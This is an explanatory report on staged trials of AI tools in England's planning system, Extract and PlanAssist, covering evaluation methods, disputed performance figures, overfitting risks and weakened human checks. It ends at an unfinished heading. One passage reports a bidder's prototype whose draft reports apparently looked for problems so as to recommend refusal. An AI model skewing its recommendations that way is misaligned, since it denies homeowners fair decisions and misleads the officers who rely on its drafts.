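# Staged trials of AI decision-support tools in public services, and what testing with professional users can and cannot show

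## What do alpha, beta and scale-out mean, and why do public bodies test AI tools in stages?

An AI decision-support tool is software that gathers, summarises or assesses material for an official who remains responsible for the decision. A planning officer might use one to collect the policies that bear on a loft conversion, and a benefits caseworker might use one to summarise a claimant's letters. Public bodies usually introduce such a tool in stages. In the alpha, they let a few users try a prototype to see whether the tool is worth building. In the beta, more users apply a working version to real cases. If the people in charge like the results, they move to the scale-out, in which they extend the tool to many more organisations, sometimes across a whole country.

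The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 calls for a "scan, pilot, scale" approach, which means looking for promising uses, trying them quickly on a small scale and extending the ones that work. An official from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) told MPs the same month that "you want to run pilots, work out what works and then scale them", according to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, whose MPs scrutinise public spending.

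Two AI tools in England's planning system illustrate these stages. Extract has gone from an idea to national availability, while Augmented Planning Decisions, which drafts assessments of planning applications, is still partway through the process.

### The phases in the Service Manual

The terms alpha and beta come from the software industry. They have fairly exact meanings in British government because the Government Digital Service defines them in its Service Manual, a handbook for teams that build online public services. The stages, in order, are discovery, alpha, private beta, public beta and live.

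Discovery is for understanding the problem. According to *How the discovery phase works*, a team typically spends four to eight weeks finding out who the users are and what laws, contracts and old computer systems would get in the way, and it builds nothing. If someone has handed the team a ready-made solution, the team should turn it back into a problem. For example, a demand for an interactive map of contact centres becomes the question of how people can find the nearest one more easily. Stopping after discovery is not a failure, since it saves the cost of an alpha. Little is at stake yet, but the team may misjudge the problem. This is a real danger with AI, because people often decide they want to use it before they have identified a problem.

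In alpha, the team builds prototypes and tries to find out where it is wrong. *How the alpha phase works* recommends testing the riskiest assumptions, those that would make the service fail if they were false. The Register to vote team, for instance, spent its alpha on connecting to the registration systems of over 400 councils, because the service would not have worked without that link. Alphas usually last six to eight weeks. The team should expect to throw its code away, and at the end it decides whether to go on to beta, repeat the alpha or stop.

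Members of the public should not have access to an alpha service. For a website where people renew a licence, this rule protects them from the prototype's mistakes. It protects them less when the tool supports decisions, because only officials use such a tool at any stage. A tool in alpha could still affect residents if its drafts feed into decisions on live cases, meaning applications that are still awaiting a decision.

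Beta has two parts, according to *How the beta phase works*. In private beta, the team invites a limited number of people to use a working service and improves it using their feedback. In public beta, which follows a formal assessment, the team opens the service to anyone who needs it. Any older service keeps running until the new one goes live, so users can fall back on it. Real cases are now at risk, though few at first. Rare faults start to matter once the service is live and has become the normal way of working. An error that occurs once in 500 cases will probably not appear in a pilot of 100 cases, but it will appear hundreds of times a year in a system that handles a few hundred thousand.

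The Government Digital Service wrote these rules for websites and forms, and it last revised the alpha guide in May 2019, before generative AI (systems that produce text or images in response to a request) reached ordinary offices. To leave alpha, a team must be confident that it can build a cost-effective service that meets users' needs, and that it will have the budget and people to do so. The team judges success by measures it chose itself during discovery. Neither the alpha guide nor the beta guide sets a minimum accuracy or requires a check on whether users notice when the service gives them false information. This omission hardly matters for an online form, but it matters a great deal for a tool that drafts an official's work.

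Teams also use the labels loosely. When the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) announced its plans for Extract, it described alpha as "an initial, internal testing phase" and in the same sentence promised to run it with more local authorities. In April 2026, Australia's Department of Finance began an "alpha trial" of a government chatbot open to up to 5,000 participants, which in Britain would be a large beta. Readers can therefore learn rather little from a stage's name. It is more useful to know how many people used the tool, on what cases, and whether its output was used in decisions.

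### How an English council decides a householder application

A householder application is a request for permission to extend or alter a home. These make up 69 per cent of all planning applications, according to *Building better planning* by i.AI (the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a DSIT team that builds AI tools for the public sector). England has around 350,000 planning applications a year, according to the government press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026), so roughly 240,000 are householder applications.

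The homeowner or their architect sends a form, drawings and a fee to the local planning authority, usually the district or borough council. Staff validate the application, which means checking that it is complete. If a drawing is missing, they return the application, and the time limit for a decision does not start. Once the application is valid, the authority notifies the neighbours, who usually have 21 days to comment. It also asks specialists for advice where needed, such as a conservation officer if the house is listed.

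A planning officer then studies the site, its planning history and the rules that apply there. The law requires a decision in line with the development plan, which is made up of the authority's adopted policies for its area, unless other relevant planning matters justify a different decision. Loss of light to the house next door is relevant, but a fall in that house's value is not. The officer writes an officer's report, which describes the proposal, deals with the policies and objections, and recommends refusal or approval, often with conditions. In most cases a senior officer signs off the recommendation under powers delegated by the council, and a few cases go to a committee of councillors.

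The authority normally has eight weeks from validation to decide. A homeowner who is refused can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, a national body. A neighbour who dislikes an approval has no such right and would have to go to court. This matters for any tool that drafts assessments, because a mistaken approval mostly lacks the obvious route to correction that a mistaken refusal has.

Planning officers spend much of their time looking things up, often in old documents, and authorities are short of staff. MHCLG's *Planning Skills and Capacity Survey 2026* (2026) reports that recruitment problems remain widespread. Both of the ministry's tools address this: Augmented Planning Decisions helps with the assessment and the report, and Extract works on the records they rely on.

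### Extract, from idea to national availability

Extract turns three kinds of scanned planning document into map data. Conservation Area documents mark places where special architectural or historic character brings extra controls. Article 4 Directions remove an owner's usual right to make certain changes without applying for planning permission. Tree Preservation Orders protect particular trees. If a house is inside one of these boundaries, that may affect the decision on its owner's application, and many of the boundaries exist only on old paper maps.

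The project began in November 2024, when MHCLG's Planning Data team started talking to i.AI about where AI might help. i.AI suggested more than 20 ideas, according to MHCLG's *Extract* (2025), and one stood out. This came close to starting with the technology rather than a problem, which discovery is supposed to prevent, though the problem here was well known and easy to measure.

An "incubation" followed, with no users involved. The two teams set targets for how accurately the software should capture text, dates, shapes and locations, and scored every version against a set of old documents paired with their modern digital records. This took twelve weeks instead of the planned eight because lining up an old map with a modern one was hard. The teams also replaced their measure of location accuracy because they decided that a fixed distance of 15 metres was a poor test. They may well have been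 right, but the change weakens the ministry's claim that the tool beat its "initial success criteria".

Extract was in alpha by June 2025, when the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, launched it at London Tech Week and committed to rolling it out across England. This commitment fits awkwardly with the Service Manual, in which alpha ends with a decision on whether to continue. After the announcement, the remaining questions were how good the tool would be and by when. Under the published roadmap, private and public beta were to start in 2025 and the live service in spring 2026.

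The fullest account of the alpha is Boring Magic's *Leading AI product innovation on planning.data.gov.uk* (2026), written by the product strategist who led the work. It also advertises the writer's services, so it probably presents the project favourably. Eight users from seven authorities took part in two rounds of testing. They understood the idea at once, but many redrew the AI's boundaries by hand in the first prototype, so the team added editing tools and improved the screen for reviewing drafts. The team then extended the alpha because it had more to learn. In December 2025 five councils were still alpha testing, and private beta was due in the new year, according to MHCLG's *A year of transforming England's planning system* (2025).

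In April 2026 the ministry was carrying out what it called final testing with a small number of authorities (MHCLG, *Extract*, 2026). It opened the tool to every authority in England on 4 June, at an event in Liverpool, and announced this to the public on 17 June in *Extract is here* (MHCLG, 2026). Neither post mentions a public beta. The alpha had overrun and the launch date had barely moved, so the delay seems to have shortened the beta. That left about five months at most to take the tool from a handful of councils to all of them.

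Government publications differ on how many authorities tested Extract before that. The figure is "over 30" in i.AI's *Extract evaluation*, 20 in the press release, and 34 in the ministry's launch post.

| Number of authorities | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Home authorities of the 8 users in two rounds of alpha research | Boring Magic |
| 5 | Councils alpha testing in December 2025 | MHCLG |
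| 20 | Authorities in "trials", including Exeter and Hillingdon | *AI tool to slash planning decision times* |
| Over 30 | Authorities in user research over six months | *Extract evaluation* |
| 34 | Authorities in user research and testing throughout development | MHCLG |
| 50 | Authorities using the tool by 17 June 2026, after release | MHCLG |

The figures of 34 and "over 30" almost certainly describe the same group, with the second figure rounded. The 20 are probably the subset that tried the tool, rather than only giving interviews or showing researchers how they work, but this is a guess because none of the publications defines the figure. Even the largest count is about a tenth of the 348 authorities that i.AI expects to publish planning data. Each authority may have been represented by only one or two people in a research session, as the eight users from seven authorities suggest.

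### Why test in stages

MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes the ministry's general method as testing promising tools with councils, gathering evidence on what works and supporting the conditions for wider adoption. There are several reasons for this approach, and some of them conflict.

The most obvious reason to test in stages is to limit harm. If Extract puts the edge of a Conservation Area on the wrong side of a street and nobody corrects it, homeowners there get wrong advice about what they may build, and the error can pass through the national data platform into other software. The ministry can trace and fix such a mistake when five councils use the tool, but this is much harder with 300, when other tools may already depend on the bad record.

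Staging also limits the money lost if a tool fails. A prototype built to be thrown away is cheap, and each later step gets more money only after the previous one has produced some evidence. The steps can be small. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, the joint planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire, spent 18 months working with the University of Liverpool on another planning tool, which uses AI to summarise public comments on draft plans. The ministry then paid a further £45,000 to try it with five more authorities, which differed in size, location, consultation software and stage of plan-making, according to MHCLG's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026). Choosing varied authorities makes sense with a small sample because the aim at this stage is to find where the tool fails.

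Trials with users also show how the work is done, which outsiders tend to misjudge. MHCLG said the biggest early lesson of Extract was that real progress came when the team went into councils and sat with the officers who make the data. Some of the issues users raise have little to do with AI. One participant in the alpha asked whether the output would load into the council's back-office system, without which speed would be worth little. Others suggested a use the designers had not planned for. Councils have few specialists in mapping software, so colleagues without those skills could run Extract and leave the specialist only to review and sign off the result. Boring Magic counts this as a gain, and it may be one, but it also changes who does the checking and how much of the original document that person has seen. A laboratory test of accuracy would not have revealed this issue.

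Professional trust is another reason for testing in stages, and the one the ministry's team talks about most. Planners' professional code of conduct requires them to base their advice on reliable evidence, and an officer who publishes a wrong boundary has to answer for it, even if software drew the line. Planners will not use a tool just because a minister recommends it. Probably the only way to persuade them is to introduce it slowly, so that they see it fail and see the faults fixed. But trust is an odd aim here, because the main safeguard in Extract is that an officer reviews every draft, and the more officers trust the tool, the less reason they have to check its drafts carefully.

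All these reasons, except perhaps the last, would also apply to a new payroll system. A problem specific to generative AI is that nobody can write down beforehand everything the tool should do and then check that it does it. A programmer who writes a rule for calculating a fee can test that rule, but a language model has no such rule for reading a faded map from 1974, so its makers can only try it on many maps and count how often it reads them correctly. In Extract, i.AI uses a technique called structured outputs, which forces the model to return its answer in a fixed format. The team can therefore guarantee that the date field will hold a date, but not that the date is right. The same document can also give different results. When i.AI ran its test set three times, the draft was good on some runs and poor on others for 14 per cent of the documents.

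The underlying model can also change during a trial. The ministry noted in April 2026 that the technology had advanced significantly since the previous summer. Such advances help the product, but they also mean that users' opinions of the 2025 prototype are only a rough guide to the tool that councils received in 2026. For generative tools, public bodies therefore have to rely on testing for some of the assurance that a written specification would provide elsewhere, and they need to keep testing after launch.

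### The complaint that pilots lead nowhere

A well-known failure of staged testing is that organisations start many pilots and learn little from them. The Public Accounts Committee made this criticism in March 2025. It relied on a survey of 87 government bodies by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, in which 70 per cent were piloting or planning uses of AI and 37 per cent had deployed any. The Committee found few examples of successful adoption at scale. It also found that DSIT, the department responsible, had "no systematic mechanism for bringing together learning from pilots", so departments risked paying repeatedly to learn the same thing. The survey was at least a year old by then, and many pilots will have been too recent to show results. The lack of a mechanism for sharing lessons is the stronger criticism, because more time alone would not fix it.

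The government accepted both of the Committee's recommendations on this. In its formal reply of June 2025, HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), it promised to collect and share lessons through the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a group of showcase projects that includes Extract, and to set out how it would choose tools for wider use, with a target of May 2026 for both. When an MP asked in December 2025 how the government was showing what had succeeded or failed in departmental pilots, the minister Ian Murray again pointed to the Exemplars, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a copy of the written answer. Relying on the Exemplars has an obvious weakness, because the next team most needs to hear about failures, and projects that a Prime Minister has chosen to showcase are unlikely to be the ones that failed.

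Extract counts in the government's favour. i.AI said plainly in its published evaluation that the tool is unsuitable for use without human review, and the team kept public notes on its progress. But i.AI believes Extract is the first AI service that a central government team has built and rolled out to local government, which would support the Committee's point that such cases had been rare.

Sharing lessons is only useful if the lessons are comparable, which is more a problem of method than of communication. The Evaluation Taskforce, a joint unit of the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, has published guidance on evaluating the impact of AI tools as an annex to the Magenta Book, the Treasury's general handbook on evaluation. An impact evaluation tries to establish what difference a tool made compared with what would have happened without it, which is harder than finding out whether users liked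 the tool or finished a task sooner in a test session. The Committee welcomed the guidance, and the Cabinet Office told the Committee that the next challenge was getting people to understand the techniques and know where to find help. *Whitehall and AI*, an Institute for Government article by Aiyar-Majeed and Gill based on two private round tables, still listed a lack of agreement on evaluation among the things that could hold back promising pilots.

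*Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* (Dunton, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the Treasury had set up a panel of outside experts to test, among other things, whether lessons from pilots were reaching other departments. One panel member is Faculty, the London AI company building Augmented Planning Decisions for the ministry with Google.

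## What has England's trial of an AI assistant for planning officers shown so far?

The first results from Augmented Planning Decisions, by then renamed PlanAssist, appeared at the end of October 2026. Officers at three councils had been trying it since May. MHCLG and Google DeepMind, the AI company building the tool with Faculty, announced that the tool had cut the time officers spend assessing home improvements by 58 per cent. DeepMind added that officers had approved more than 70 per cent of its draft reports without changes. *Un 58 % menos de tiempo y más del 70 %*, an article on the Spanish news site OKdiario, compared the two announcements and found that neither organisation had disclosed how many cases the figures were based on, how the time saved had been measured, or how many mistakes the tool had made.

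### From application form to draft report

PlanAssist runs on Gemini, Google's AI model, which can interpret images as well as text. According to OKdiario, the tool runs a series of checks and then produces a draft report. Suppose a homeowner in a Conservation Area wants to convert her loft and add a dormer, a window that projects from a sloping roof. The tool works from her application form and drawings, a map of the site and photographs.

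The tool first checks that the applicant has supplied everything the council needs. Mistakes at this stage cause delays. The tool may overlook a missing drawing, which the officer may not discover until weeks later, or it may report a drawing as missing when it is there, which may lead the council to send back a complete application.

Next, the tool looks for restrictions on the site, such as the Conservation Area and any protected trees. This step depends on the council's digital records, so a search will not find an old Tree Preservation Order that nobody has digitised. The government's June press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, describes the data from Extract as a foundation for later tools, so a boundary that Extract draws wrongly could appear in a PlanAssist report.

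The tool then compares the proposal with local and national planning policy. Some policies set measurable limits, such as how far an extension may project. Others require officers to judge whether a design respects the character of the area, and two experienced officers may disagree about that. According to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), the ministry also wants the tool to find precedents (earlier decisions on similar proposals). The ministry is working with the Planning Inspectorate and other experts on how the tool handles this material.

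The tool also looks for neighbours' objections. One neighbour may complain that the dormer would overlook his garden, and another that the builders' vans will be a nuisance. Normally only the first complaint is relevant to the decision, so a useful summary has to separate the relevant objections from the rest as well as shorten them.

Finally, PlanAssist drafts a report that cites its sources. According to Faculty's *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system*, the tool recommends approval, approval with conditions or refusal. Officers can edit the report, see what information each part of the analysis is based on, and add to, amend or overrule the recommendation.

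The citations should make some mistakes easy to catch, since an officer can follow one to check whether the policy means what the draft claims. They don't help with omissions, because a draft has no link to a policy that the tool failed to find. To notice an omission, the officer has to know the policy already or repeat the search that the tool is supposed to do for them.

MHCLG Digital describes the tool as handling the administration around a decision, leaving the officer to balance competing considerations. That seems to understate the tool's role. A recommendation to refuse a dormer in a Conservation Area already includes a judgement about how much harm the dormer would do and whether anything outweighs it. The officer can reject that judgement but still starts from it. For a plain rear extension that nobody objects to, there is little to balance, so the distinction hardly matters.

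### Choosing a supplier by working prototype

The government opened the competition for the contract in November 2025 and awarded it in February 2026 to Google Cloud and DeepMind, with Faculty as delivery partner. It used the "competitive flexible procedure" introduced by the Procurement Act 2023. According to *Building better planning*, the new powers shorten the process and allow a public body to judge bids on live demonstrations as well as paperwork. Each bidder had to build a working prototype, which planners and other experts then assessed.

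Asking bidders to demonstrate their software is sensible, since buyers can learn little from a written bid about how well a language model reads a drawing. But a demonstration covers only a few planning applications, and the bidder has had time to prepare for it.

In October 2026, Mike Kiely, who chairs the Planning Officers Society, told a London Assembly committee about advising one of the bidders, a California-based company that he did not name (Osley, 2026, *AI planning tool had 'personality' bent on rejecting applications*). The company had run three or four applications through its system, using data that he thought came from Islington and Camden. As a team leader, Kiely used to be able to tell which officer had written a report, and he recognised a character in these drafts too. The system seemed to look for a problem and then treat it as grounds for refusal. When he raised this, the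 company told him, "Oh, it will learn."

Kiely did not suggest that this system became PlanAssist, and three or four applications are very few. Still, he described a fault that a check of the facts could miss, because every measurement and policy reference in the drafts might be right while the reasoning always favours the same outcome. The ministry could test PlanAssist for this fairly cheaply by running it on past applications and comparing how often it and the officers recommended refusal. A bias towards approval would be harder for a reader to spot, because most householder applications deserve approval.

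The government values the contract at £8.2 million, while Osley gives £6.9 million. VAT at 20 per cent would roughly explain the difference, so the lower figure may exclude tax.

### The alpha in Barnet, Camden and Dorset

The alpha began in early May 2026 in the London boroughs of Barnet and Camden and in Dorset, a largely rural area in the south-west. All three councils had volunteered. The ministry picked them because they differ in their surroundings and computer systems, so the trial would show whether the prototype could work across those differences.

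The trial's stated purpose was to find out whether the prototype "genuinely delivers value for planning officers". Officers were also to help design it, and the ministry expected their input to change it significantly. Barnet's cabinet member for homes, Ross Houston, welcomed the council's direct influence on the design. Some of the people judging the tool had therefore helped to shape it, and officers who were given a feature they asked for will probably rate the tool more highly than officers new to it. Involving testers in the design is normal and even useful in an alpha, but it makes the results a poor predictor of how other councils will respond to the tool.

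The ministry's larger aim is to halve the time an average householder application takes, from eight weeks to four. In June, Google DeepMind (2026) also set itself the goal of cutting decision times by 50 per cent. MHCLG Digital mentions "near instant processing for routine decisions" as a long-term goal. That seems incompatible with officers giving each case real attention and neighbours having their three weeks to comment. The ministry has not said that PlanAssist will do this soon.

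About six weeks in, the ministry reported that planners who had started testing the prototype saw it as a way to make their jobs more satisfying and more efficient. The ministry planned to decide at the end of the summer whether to extend the testing, and it announced the extension on 30 October. By then the alpha had run for almost six months, compared with the usual six to eight weeks given in the Service Manual.

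### What the 58 and 70 per cent figures cover

Sources describe the 58 per cent figure differently. According to Osley, the government said the tool cut officers' time on "key tasks" by 58 per cent. Larter and Thacker (2026) put the reduction in assessment times at "up to 58%" in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, posted on DeepMind's website the day after the ministry's release. OKdiario noticed that the same post elsewhere gives 58 per cent as the average.

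The published wording does not make clear what the 58 per cent measures. It can hardly be both the average and the maximum, unless every case saved the same share of time. It could be the average at the council that did best, or for the task on which the tool helped most. That would fit both wordings, and would mean that the other councils or tasks saved less. If it is the average across all cases, "up to" understates the result.

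The 58 per cent saving also applies only to "key tasks", not to all the work on an application. Suppose an application takes five hours of an officer's time, and the tasks measured in the trial take up three of them. Saving 58 per cent of those three hours would save about an hour and three-quarters, or 35 per cent of the total. The officer still has to visit the site where necessary, talk to the applicant and deal with the specialists' advice. Nor does the saving in officers' time measure how much sooner the homeowner gets a decision, since much of the wait passes while nobody is working on the case.

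How the team made the comparison could change the figure just as much. The most convincing method would be to time officers on similar applications, randomly assigned to be assessed with or without the tool, including the time they spend checking and correcting the draft. A weaker method would be to ask officers how long an assessment usually takes and compare their answers with timed sessions on the prototype. People are often poor at estimating how long routine work takes them, and they may work faster when they know someone is timing them, so a figure of 58 per cent from this method would deserve much less trust than the same figure from the first.

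The 70 per cent figure is the share of reports that officers accepted, not the share that were right. It would be informative if the ministry broke down the remainder, somewhat under 30 per cent, by the kind of change officers made. Fixing a typing error and reversing a recommendation both count as changes, but only the reversal would have affected the homeowner.

All the figures come from organisations that are paying for the tool or building it, and OKdiario found no published independent evaluation. The figures could still be accurate, since a large saving is plausible for work that involves so much looking up and writing out. But the government has already shown with Extract that it can publish more than this. i.AI's evaluation of that tool described the test documents and reported where the tool's drafts fell short. The case for publishing the same information about PlanAssist is stronger,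 because it recommends outcomes on people's homes.

### Camden's 100 past applications

According to Osley, Camden council said in an October freedom of information reply that its officers had not used PlanAssist on any live Camden application. The council had given the project team roughly 100 recently decided householder applications to help develop the tool. It expected to use PlanAssist on live applications in the beta, but nobody had yet set a date.

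The October figures therefore cannot show that Camden residents got faster decisions. The officers' time savings must come from past or invented cases, from the other two councils, or both. The test conditions also differ from real work, because an officer risks nothing by approving a draft report on a loft that the council dealt with months ago, while approving one on a live case could put a mistake into a legal decision.

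Camden's answer covered only its own testing, and the public statements about Barnet and Dorset are vaguer. In June the government said the prototype was in early-stage testing at all three councils, but did not say whether the tests used live or past applications. It now describes the beta as the phase with real cases, which suggests that Barnet and Dorset did not use the alpha on real cases either, but this is an inference.

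Camden's caution was good practice. By testing on past applications, a team can find faults without exposing any resident to them, and can compare the tool's drafts with the officers' decisions. This is a problem only if the team also evaluates the tool on the same applications it used to build it.

Developers improve a system like this by running it on examples, studying the failures and adjusting the model's instructions. For example, the prototype might misread the depth of rear extensions because some architects put the measurement in an unusual corner of the drawing. The team could add an instruction to look in that corner, run the same 100 applications again and find that the error is gone. The tool would have improved, but by less than the second run suggests, because the team would have fixed only the faults those 100 applications exposed. Applications from other architects and other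 streets will expose different faults. After a few rounds, a high score on the original 100 mostly reflects how thoroughly the team has corrected the tool's errors on those applications.

Testing on decided applications carries a further risk. If the team gives the model some of the officers' reports on them as examples of good work, the tool can do well on those cases by copying. Councils also publish planning decisions online, so the underlying model may have been trained on some of them. This is less likely for Camden's applications because they were recent.

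The standard remedy is to set some applications aside before development starts and not use them until the final test. With only 100 applications, holding back 30 would leave the team 70 to learn from and still give it rather few to test on. A tool that makes a serious mistake in one application out of ten would have about a 4 per cent chance of handling all 30 without one. It would be better to test on applications from councils that had no part in the design. It is unclear whether the project team held back any of Camden's 100 applications, or whether those applications contributed to the October figures at all.

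### A year of live applications at 15 councils

The beta should provide much stronger evidence. Officers will use PlanAssist on real applications for 12 months, in what the Service Manual calls a private beta. Twelve councils are to join the original three, slightly more than the nine or ten the government mentioned in June. The new councils are Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster.

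England's householder applications average roughly 700 a year for each planning authority, so 15 average councils would handle about 10,000 a year. A fault that affects one application in 500 is too rare to show up reliably among Camden's 100, but it would occur about 20 times in 10,000. It might still go unnoticed, because a live case has no finished decision to compare the draft with.

The new councils will join in three groups. If the groups start some months apart, the ministry can compare councils that have the tool with councils still waiting for it. To do this, it would need to collect the same measurements from the waiting councils, starting before they receive PlanAssist. But if the groups began four months apart, the last would have only four months of use by the end of the year, and its officers would still be getting used to the software.

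If the trials go well, the government wants to offer PlanAssist to every council in England by the end of 2027, though no council will have to use it. A 12-month beta that started in January 2027 would not finish until that deadline, so the ministry would probably have to prepare the national offer before seeing the full results.

Voluntary use protects councils that are not convinced by PlanAssist, but the evidence will be harder to interpret if individual officers can also choose when to use it. They may well use it for simple extensions and handle the awkward cases themselves. PlanAssist would then look fast and reliable partly because officers had given it easier cases. To correct for this, the ministry would need records of applications handled without the tool as well as with it.

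Live applications will also attract objections written by AI, which a set of past cases may underrepresent. Nissa Shahid of the engineering firm Arup told the London Assembly committee that opponents of a development, who once shared a template letter, can now generate a response for £99. Kiely had asked two chatbots to object to a neighbour's plan to build a house at the end of the garden. Each produced four or five pages that sounded good but that he considered "complete rubbish". He expected planning departments to use an AI tool to summarise each such letter in a few bullet points.

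This matters for the step in which PlanAssist looks for objections. A long letter full of confident but invented policy references is harder to summarise safely than a short complaint about lost light, and a real point in it can be missed. Lauren Andres, a professor of planning at University College London, warned the committee that AI might also favour people with better technical skills, who would be able to influence the algorithm. Neither witness offered measurements, and most householder applications probably attract few objections. But the letters that PlanAssist receives in late 2027 may differ from those in Camden's past cases, so a test on the older letters could overstate how well the tool works.

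The London Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026) reports that the committee was still investigating in late November. The committee was due to question planners from four boroughs that week, including Barnet, which took part in the alpha, and Lambeth, which will join the beta.

### No committee behind the officer

The law on who decides planning applications changed on 31 October 2026, the day after the ministry announced the beta. Under the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025, a national scheme of delegation now sets out which applications officers can decide and which go to a committee of councillors, according to Legal 500's *Local Authority View* (2026). Councils used to settle this largely for themselves. Officers now decide householder applications. In June the government said the change would speed up decisions on, for example, larger home extensions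 and loft conversions.

Few householder applications went to committee even before this, so the number affected is small. But those that did were not typical. They usually got there because neighbours objected strongly or a local councillor "called them in", which means asking for the committee to decide. The committee considered the officer's report in public, and an objector could often point out an error in it, such as a wrong distance between two houses. This check was erratic, and councillors sometimes refused good applications for bad reasons, but it gave people outside the planning department a chance to correct the report before the decision. Now only the planning officer and the senior officer who signs off the recommendation check the draft report on a householder application before the decision.

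The Local Government Association, which represents councils, objects to the scheme on democratic grounds and does not mention AI. WiredGov's *Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact* (2026) reports that the association wants the government to bring its promised review forward from 2028 to 2027. A 2027 review would also benefit PlanAssist, because reviewers could look at how officers decide alone while the beta was still running, rather than in 2028, when the tool may already be available everywhere.

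The Planning Inspectorate provides a further check, but only on some cases. In September 2026 it updated its guidance on AI in evidence submitted to it. A council that has used AI to summarise objections must still provide the originals, according to *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026), so an inspector can see whether a summary left out something important. But neighbours cannot appeal, so if PlanAssist leaves out a neighbour's best argument and the council approves the extension, no inspector will compare the summary with the neighbour's letter.

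The new scheme also makes it harder to tell whether PlanAssist is speeding up decisions. Applications that no longer wait for a committee meeting will move faster with or without AI. The government says it has recruited 420 planning professionals, and planning fees were due to rise in December 2026, which would give councils more to spend. If the average householder decision falls from eight weeks to six during 2027, the ministry will need figures from councils without PlanAssist to work out how much of the improvement came from the tool.

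## How accurate are the tool's drafts, and what counts as a correct answer?

Neither the ministry nor Google DeepMind has published an accuracy figure for PlanAssist. i.AI has published several for Extract, which is easier to score because, for many old documents, a council officer has already drawn the same boundary by hand. Testers can use that boundary as the reference answer, meaning the human-made record or decision against which they score a tool's output. A report on a loft conversion is harder to score because two competent officers can read the same application and make opposite recommendations. Testers therefore have to decide what counts as a correct answer before they score anything.

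### Scoring a boundary

i.AI ran Extract on 413 documents: 211 for Conservation Areas, 80 Article 4 Directions and 122 Tree Preservation Orders. According to *Extract evaluation*, it chose ten authorities for each type, so as to reflect England's regions and its mix of town and country. It then took every Conservation Area and Article 4 document it could find from those authorities. Tree orders are far more numerous, so it took only 3 to 4 per cent of each authority's, spread across their dates.

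The team compared drafted areas with hand-drawn ones using intersection over union, which is the area of land inside both shapes divided by the area inside at least one of them. A perfect match scores 100 per cent, and shapes that do not overlap score zero. i.AI counted a Conservation Area or Article 4 draft as good if it scored at least 80 per cent.

Suppose the true area is a square with sides of 100 metres, and the draft has the right size and shape but is 10 metres too far east. The two squares share 9,000 square metres and together cover 11,000, so the score is 82 per cent and the draft passes. If it were 12 metres too far east, it would score 79 per cent and fail. The measure penalises drafts that are too large as well as those that are too small. If the score measured only how much of the true area the draft covered, a draft covering the whole town would score 100 per cent.

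Because the threshold is relative, it allows bigger errors on bigger areas. A square with sides of 500 metres can be 50 metres out of place and still score 82 per cent. On a street of terraced houses five metres wide, that could put ten homes on the wrong side of the line. i.AI acknowledges that a "good quality" draft may still contain errors, and says it set the threshold to pick out drafts needing only minor edits. The success rates therefore measure how often Extract gives officers a useful starting point, rather than how often an unedited boundary would be right.

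The test for tree orders is looser. A draft passes if at least 80 per cent of its trees and zones (groups, areas or woodlands) are close to the right place. A tree must be within 10 metres of its correct position, and a zone must overlap the correct one by at least 30 per cent. i.AI allows this margin because small, simple shapes are hard for Extract to position and easy for users to correct. But 10 metres is wider than many gardens, so a passing draft could show a protected tree in the garden next door. Digital Land's progress note on the project, *Meetings and partings*, says users in the alpha told the team that accurate shapes were very important.

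| Document type | Documents tested | What counts as a good draft | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation Area | 211 | At least 80% overlap with the hand-drawn area | 81–89% |
| Article 4 Direction | 80 | At least 80% overlap with the hand-drawn area | 40–58% |
| Tree Preservation Order | 122 | At least 80% of trees and zones close to the right place | 58–72% |
| All types | 413 | As above | 59–72% |

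The ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals, which allow for chance in which documents were sampled. i.AI calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the test results and measuring how much the success rate varies. If i.AI redrew individual documents rather than whole authorities, the ranges are probably too narrow, because maps from the same authority tend to be similar in style and scan quality.

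The overall rate is almost the same as the rate for tree orders because i.AI adjusted it to the national mix of documents, about nine in ten of which are tree orders. Extract does best on Conservation Areas, but councils need it least there because they have already published 86 to 88 per cent of them on the national data platform, compared with 16 to 20 per cent of their tree orders.

Article 4 Directions required a second kind of score, because each one lists the rights it takes away from owners and Extract has to pick these from a fixed set of options. Precision is the share of Extract's picks that appear in the human record. Recall is the share of the rights in the human record that Extract picked. If the record lists five rights and Extract picks six, of which four are correct, its precision is 67 per cent and its recall is 80 per cent. i.AI required at least 80 per cent on both, so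 this draft would fail on precision. i.AI estimates that 69 to 88 per cent of drafts would pass, but with less confidence than for the maps, because few of the human records had this field filled in.

Low precision means telling some homeowners that they need permission when they don't. Low recall means telling others that they can go ahead when the council has removed that right, and they may discover the mistake only after building.

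### Where the drafts go wrong

Extract draws a boundary in three steps, and the steps tend to fail for different reasons. It first looks for a map in the scanned document. This nearly always works if the document is the right type and contains a map, although a map split across several pages can cause problems.

It then has to place the old map on a modern one. It uses the names printed on the map to find the neighbourhood, and the shapes of roads and buildings to line the two up. In user testing this step failed on a tree order from Stoke-on-Trent whose map named a bowling club but no roads. It is also difficult to place faded maps, maps of a single property, and maps of rural areas with few landmarks or of places that have changed a lot since the map was made.

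Finally, Extract traces the area or the trees, but it struggles with dotted lines, hatching and crowded maps. For example, it did not draw the boundary correctly for a Camden document on the Regent's Canal, whose map showed two Conservation Areas along with listed buildings and development sites in various colours.

Extract does the placing and tracing separately, so an officer can often keep one when the other is wrong. This makes a poor draft more useful than the success rates suggest, but still not safe to publish. i.AI concludes that Extract is "not suitable to be an automated solution". Councils have roughly 160,000 tree orders left to publish. If Extract processed all of them and nobody checked the results, about 55,000 would fall below even the looser standard, based on the middle of i.AI's range.

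### Three runs on the same document

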